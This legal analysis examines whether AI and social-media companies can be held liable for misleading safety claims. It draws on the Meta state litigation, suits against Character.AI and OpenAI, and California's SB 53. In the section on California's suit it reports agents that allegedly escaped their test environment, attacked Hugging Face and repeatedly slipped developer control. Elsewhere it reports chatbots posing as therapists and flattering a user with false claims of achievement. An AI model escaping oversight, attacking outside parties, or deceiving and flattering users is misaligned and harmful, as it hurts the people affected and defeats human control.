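Proving reliance is much less of an obstacle for a state attorney general than for private plaintiffs, whose claims it defeated in *Bogard* and weakened in *Yolo*. Twenty-nine states sued Meta in federal court in 2023 under their consumer protection statutes and a federal law on children's privacy. They alleged that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to teenagers while telling the public otherwise.

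Meta asked for summary judgment, which ends all or part of a case without a trial if the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused on June 29, 2026, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The states had offered evidence of more than a hundred allegedly deceptive statements, but to her evident annoyance neither side had given her a list of the ones at issue. She discussed four about addiction:

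- Meta told the BBC in 2018 that "at no stage" did wanting something to be addictive play a part in its design process.
- Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Congress in 2021: "I don't believe the research suggests that our products are addictive."
- Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, told Congress the same year that she disagreed with calling the products addictive.
- A senator asked Davis whether Meta's business model was to keep more people's eyes on its services for longer. She answered that this was "not actually how we build our products."

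Unlike Yolo's notices, these statements concerned Meta's own products and did not depend on what any user did. The states also had documents to challenge the statements, including an internal presentation that described addiction as common on Instagram and an employee's written remark that "IG is a drug". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, agreed under questioning that Meta knew "problematic use" was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users.

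None of Meta's seven arguments against the deception claims relied on Section 230. One was that its statements could not be false because the standard psychiatric manuals do not list social media addiction. Gonzalez Rogers answered that Meta had denied in general terms that its products were addictive, without mentioning any diagnosis, and that a jury could judge the denial by its ordinary meaning.

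The states had to prove different things under different statutes. By Meta's count, thirteen states required some form of knowledge. The states argued that some of their laws required only a tendency to mislead, not falsity. Gonzalez Rogers did not decide this because a jury could find the statements false anyway. Some laws required the statements to matter to consumers' decisions, and she found enough evidence of that for a trial. But her ruling on deception did not depend on whether any particular teenager had joined Instagram because of Mosseri's testimony, and the states did not need to certify a class. In *Bogard*, by contrast, the claims under consumer protection statutes had failed partly because the women could not show the personal losses those laws require, such as the loss of money or property that private plaintiffs must show under Oregon's law.

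The two judges also treated testimony to Congress differently. DeMarchi thought TikTok's testimony could not support the women's claims. Gonzalez Rogers let the states use Meta's, because they had evidence that Meta deliberately spread such statements to the public afterward.

Meta argued that 62 of the statements were puffery, too vague to be actionable. Gonzalez Rogers declined to assess them one by one. She had held earlier that a statement harmless on its own may be deceptive as part of a wider scheme to hide serious risks. That approach is far less favorable to companies than the one in *Grindr*, where the judges considered a single sentence by itself. It is also less predictable, because a company cannot tell from a statement's wording whether it will be actionable.

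Her order meant only that a jury could find deception. The trial began in August 2026, but within about a week, before any verdict, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to settle with 47 states (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial over teen*). The deal also covered claims about design and children's data, so nobody can say how much of the money was for the statements.

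In a separate New Mexico case, a jury found in September 2026 that Facebook had deceived users about privacy, and counted more than 43 million violations of the state's consumer protection law. According to Associated Press' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users about* (2026), a judge then ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, and the verdict covered content moderation as well as privacy. But Schuettler (2026), in *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*, wrote on the day of the verdict that jurors found the state had not proven its claims about the removal of harmful content. If she is right, the state lost on the statements most like Yolo's, even though it did not have to show that any user relied on them.

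## Applying the ruling to AI companies' safety claims

The argument for holding AI companies liable for their safety claims has four steps:

1. A company writes its own safety claims, so they aren't information from "another information content provider".
2. The duty not to mislead people, or to keep a promise, comes from making the claim. It doesn't come from publishing what users write.
3. The company can meet that duty by correcting the claim, without monitoring anyone's messages.
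4. Section 230 is therefore no defense to a suit over the claim.

The first three steps follow Siler's and DeMarchi's reasoning and are hard to fault, but the argument extends to AI only by analogy. No court appears to have applied the Yolo ruling to an AI company, and the states suing AI companies rely mainly on their own consumer protection statutes. The argument also removes only one defense, and the Yolo plaintiffs lost in May 2026 on other grounds.

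### The claims under attack

The closest link between Yolo and AI is a case about another anonymous messaging app, NGL. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, sued NGL's maker with the Los Angeles district attorney in July 2024, six weeks before the Yolo ruling. NGL had advertised "world class AI content moderation" that would filter out bullying, and the FTC alleged that this was false. Like Yolo, NGL promised to unmask people, but it charged for this through a subscription that was supposed to reveal who had sent a message. Subscribers got only hints. NGL and its founders agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering anonymous messaging to minors. Because they settled, no judge decided whether the AI claim was deceptive or whether Section 230 protected it.

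Kentucky filed the first state suit over harm from a chatbot on January 8, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The defendant, Character Technologies, runs Character.AI, where people talk to customizable characters. In Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), lawyers from O'Melveny summarize the claims at issue as assurances that the service is "safe and age appropriate for minors". Kentucky also objects to labels presenting chatbots as "psychologists", "therapists" and "doctors". The labels are easier to challenge because anyone can check whether a chatbot is a doctor. But users create many of the characters, and Character Technologies could argue that Section 230 protects the company from liability for labels users wrote.

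The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) was filed on June 1 against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. It challenges several safety claims, including the description of safety on OpenAI's website as "core to our mission" and a LinkedIn post that promoted ChatGPT as helping to keep teenagers safe by default. Florida also accuses OpenAI of falsely representing that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. The complaint alleges that the company evaluated its GPT-4o model for one week instead of months so it could launch a day before a Google release, and it quotes an employee as saying, "We basically failed at the process."

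The most precise safety promise in the complaint plays only a minor part in it. Altman had pledged a fifth of OpenAI's computing power to a team working on how to keep advanced AI from acting against humanity, and Florida alleges that the team got 1 or 2 percent. A court could check that figure, but Florida uses the pledge as evidence of how Altman runs the company and leaves it off its list of deceptive statements to consumers. The omission makes sense, since hardly anyone would have chosen a chatbot because of how the company divided its computing power.

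On October 14, 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks. Some also want courts to restrict work on self-improving AI until developers can show that it is aligned with human values. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) describes their allegation about safety testing in nearly the same words as Florida's.

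*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, putting the charge more bluntly: "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe while it's giving dangerous medical advice". It matters a good deal whether OpenAI ever made such an unqualified claim. In its more careful reply to the suits, the company said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". That reply is itself a safety claim. "Industry-leading" is close to puffery, but the company also mentioned parental controls and break reminders, and whether those exist is a question of fact.

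California's suit of November 16, 2026, concerns the claims closest to the worries of AI safety researchers. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. It also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

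Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reported OpenAI's response that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified. Even if other labs have the same problem, OpenAI's description of its own testing could have been misleading. Section 230 has little bearing on this part of the case because OpenAI, not a user, made the assurances.

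### Two rulings

Two courts have ruled on related claims. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her case proceed, including claims for wrongful death and deceptive practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). Garcia had alleged, among other things, that characters passed themselves off as real people and licensed therapists. This alleged deception was in the chatbot's output, not in a company's statement about its safety practices. The company's main defense was the First Amendment. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

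The other ruling came from the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears many corporate disputes. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) reports that Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick granted partial summary judgment in a fraud case over inflated claims about AI. A company can be liable for fraud if it presents its AI as a working product to attract investment when it isn't one. The ruling weakens the argument that all talk about AI is hype nobody takes seriously. But it concerned what a product could do, and investors can usually show reliance much more easily than someone who downloads a free app.

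### Section 230 may not cover chatbots at all

Siler barred the design claims against Yolo because all the harm came from messages that users wrote, but no other user writes the dangerous advice a chatbot might give a teenager.

Section 230 also defines a content provider to include anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, lawyers for a victim's family have used this definition against OpenAI, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*. They argue that OpenAI is a content provider because it helps create ChatGPT's responses.

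OpenAI could answer that ChatGPT learned from other people's text and responds to what users type. That argument might work where a chatbot reproduces a web page or repeats a user's own words. It is much less persuasive for the conversations in Florida's complaint. ChatGPT told Allan Brooks, who had never finished high school, that he had shattered modern cryptography, a claim nobody else had written about him.

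Whether Section 230 protects chatbot companies remains an open question. When the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued in August 2025, Semafor called a possible Section 230 defense the "big question" for OpenAI. AI Standard of Care's *Companion Chatbots* lists it among the defenses OpenAI raised in its response. If courts reject the defense, plaintiffs can sue over a chatbot's design without having to find a false statement on the company's website. In *Garcia*, the judge was willing to treat the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself, which suggests how such suits might go.

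AI companies could still invoke the First Amendment as a defense. But the law professor Mary Anne Franks pointed out in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that even if a chatbot's output counts as speech, it doesn't automatically get constitutional protection.

The Yolo ruling addresses a defense that AI companies may not have, and this difference favors plaintiffs. Someone hurt by a chatbot might do better to sue over the product and use the safety claims as supporting evidence. Misrepresentation claims matter more when the complaint is about testing or oversight and the product has not injured the person suing.

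### Vagueness, reliance and causation

Plaintiffs suing AI companies would still face the obstacles that defeated the Yolo plaintiffs. "Core to our mission" is at least as vague as Grindr's "safe and secure environment", which the Ninth Circuit found too general to enforce. The court's other reason in Grindr was that the sentence described a moderation policy. That reason applies poorly to a chatbot because the company isn't moderating other people's posts.

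Chatbots also make it harder to prove that a statement was false. If a chatbot answers a thousand distressed teenagers well and one terribly, the terrible answer does not disprove a claim that it "helps" keep teenagers safe. A plaintiff would need evidence of how often the chatbot fails and what the company knew when it made the claim. Most of that evidence is in the company's own records, like the internal documents the states used against Meta.

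Reliance is even harder to prove, because few people read a company's safety pages before using its chatbot. Even a parent who did read them would have to show that knowing the truth would have changed what happened. A victim like Hugging Face, which the agents attacked from outside, may have had no reason to rely on OpenAI's statements about its testing.

State enforcers have an easier job. Florida only needs to show that a statement or omission was "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to the consumer's detriment. It doesn't have to produce a parent who read the LinkedIn post. It can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation is willful if the company should have known its conduct was deceptive. But vague claims are still a problem for Florida, because a reasonable consumer doesn't take a mission statement as a guarantee.

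### Would liability reward silence?

The worry that liability will make companies say less about safety is more serious for AI companies than it was for Yolo. Researchers and governments depend on AI companies to report what their models can do and how their safeguards fail, and a cautious lawyer would advise the companies to leave out anything the law doesn't require.

A suit from November 2026 shows why a company might say less about the dangers of AI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), brought with three other nonprofits against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on a roughly 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". The plaintiffs argue that the companies are right about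 the danger and must therefore stop.

Companies that stay silent also risk liability. Florida's law covers misleading omissions, and the state's complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to warn people. The nonprofits also quote Anthropic's securities filing, where the law requires companies to describe major risks to investors. This suggests it would be better to require disclosure and punish false disclosures.

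California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does this for catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It requires large AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage these risks. It also forbids developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their most advanced models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

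Only the state attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties, which apply to large developers and go up to $1 million per violation. That is small for a company valued at over $850 billion in Florida's complaint. The ban also leaves out most of what the states are suing over, since claims about teenagers' safety rarely concern catastrophic risk. And a company largely chooses its own thresholds, so it can keep its framework vague. Still, SB 53 prevents companies from staying silent, which no misrepresentation claim can do.

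### Three statements from an invented company

The following example is invented. Larkspur sells a chatbot to families and has published three statements:

- "Our model is designed to be safe."
- "We alert parents when a teenager shows acute distress."
- "We will not release a model above risk level X without safeguard Y."

In March, Larkspur switches off the parental alerts because they produce too many false alarms, but it leaves the second statement on its sign-up page. In May, a 15-year-old repeatedly tells the chatbot that he wants to die. His mother gets no alert, and he ends up in hospital. In June, Larkspur releases a model that its own tests place above level X, before finishing safeguard Y.

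| | "Designed to be safe" | "We alert parents" | "We will not release" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Low | High, though "acute distress" has unclear edges | High, if Larkspur has defined X and Y |
| Audience | Everyone | Parents | Mostly regulators, researchers and investors |
| Falsity | Hard to show unless Larkspur did no real safety work | False from March | A broken promise, and a lie only if Larkspur never meant to keep it |
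| Reliance | Weak | Strong for a parent who read it and signed up | Weak for ordinary users |

The mother has little chance of winning a claim based on the first statement. A state attorney general might cite it as part of a wider pattern of deception, as the states did with Meta's milder statements.

Her claim over the second statement is much stronger than any the Yolo plaintiffs had. Larkspur was addressing parents, who were meant to rely on the alerts, while Yolo addressed its threats to the bullies. Her son's messages count as acute distress on any reading, so no court has to decide the limits of that term. If she signed up before March, the statement was true at the time, and she would have to argue that Larkspur broke a promise or misled her by leaving the statement up. She must also show that an alert would have reached her in time to help, and that she would have acted on it.

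The case would be harder if Larkspur had left the alerts running and they had missed her son. "We alert parents" could mean every time or most of the time, and a court might accept either. Florida's complaint describes real alerts that are more limited than Larkspur's promise, because a parent must first link accounts with the child, and even then ChatGPT sends alerts only in "limited situations". A company that stated those limits next to its promise would be much harder to sue for deception.

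The third statement concerns the greatest danger but gives the mother no useful claim, because she never relied on it and the June release didn't injure her son. An investor or a business customer whose contract repeated the promise might have a claim. SB 53 fits this statement better. If Larkspur is a large developer and the promise is in its published framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty for the release itself, without proving that Larkspur lied or that anyone relied on the promise. But SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. If Larkspur had raised level X in May and explained why, it might have released the same model in June without breaking its promise.
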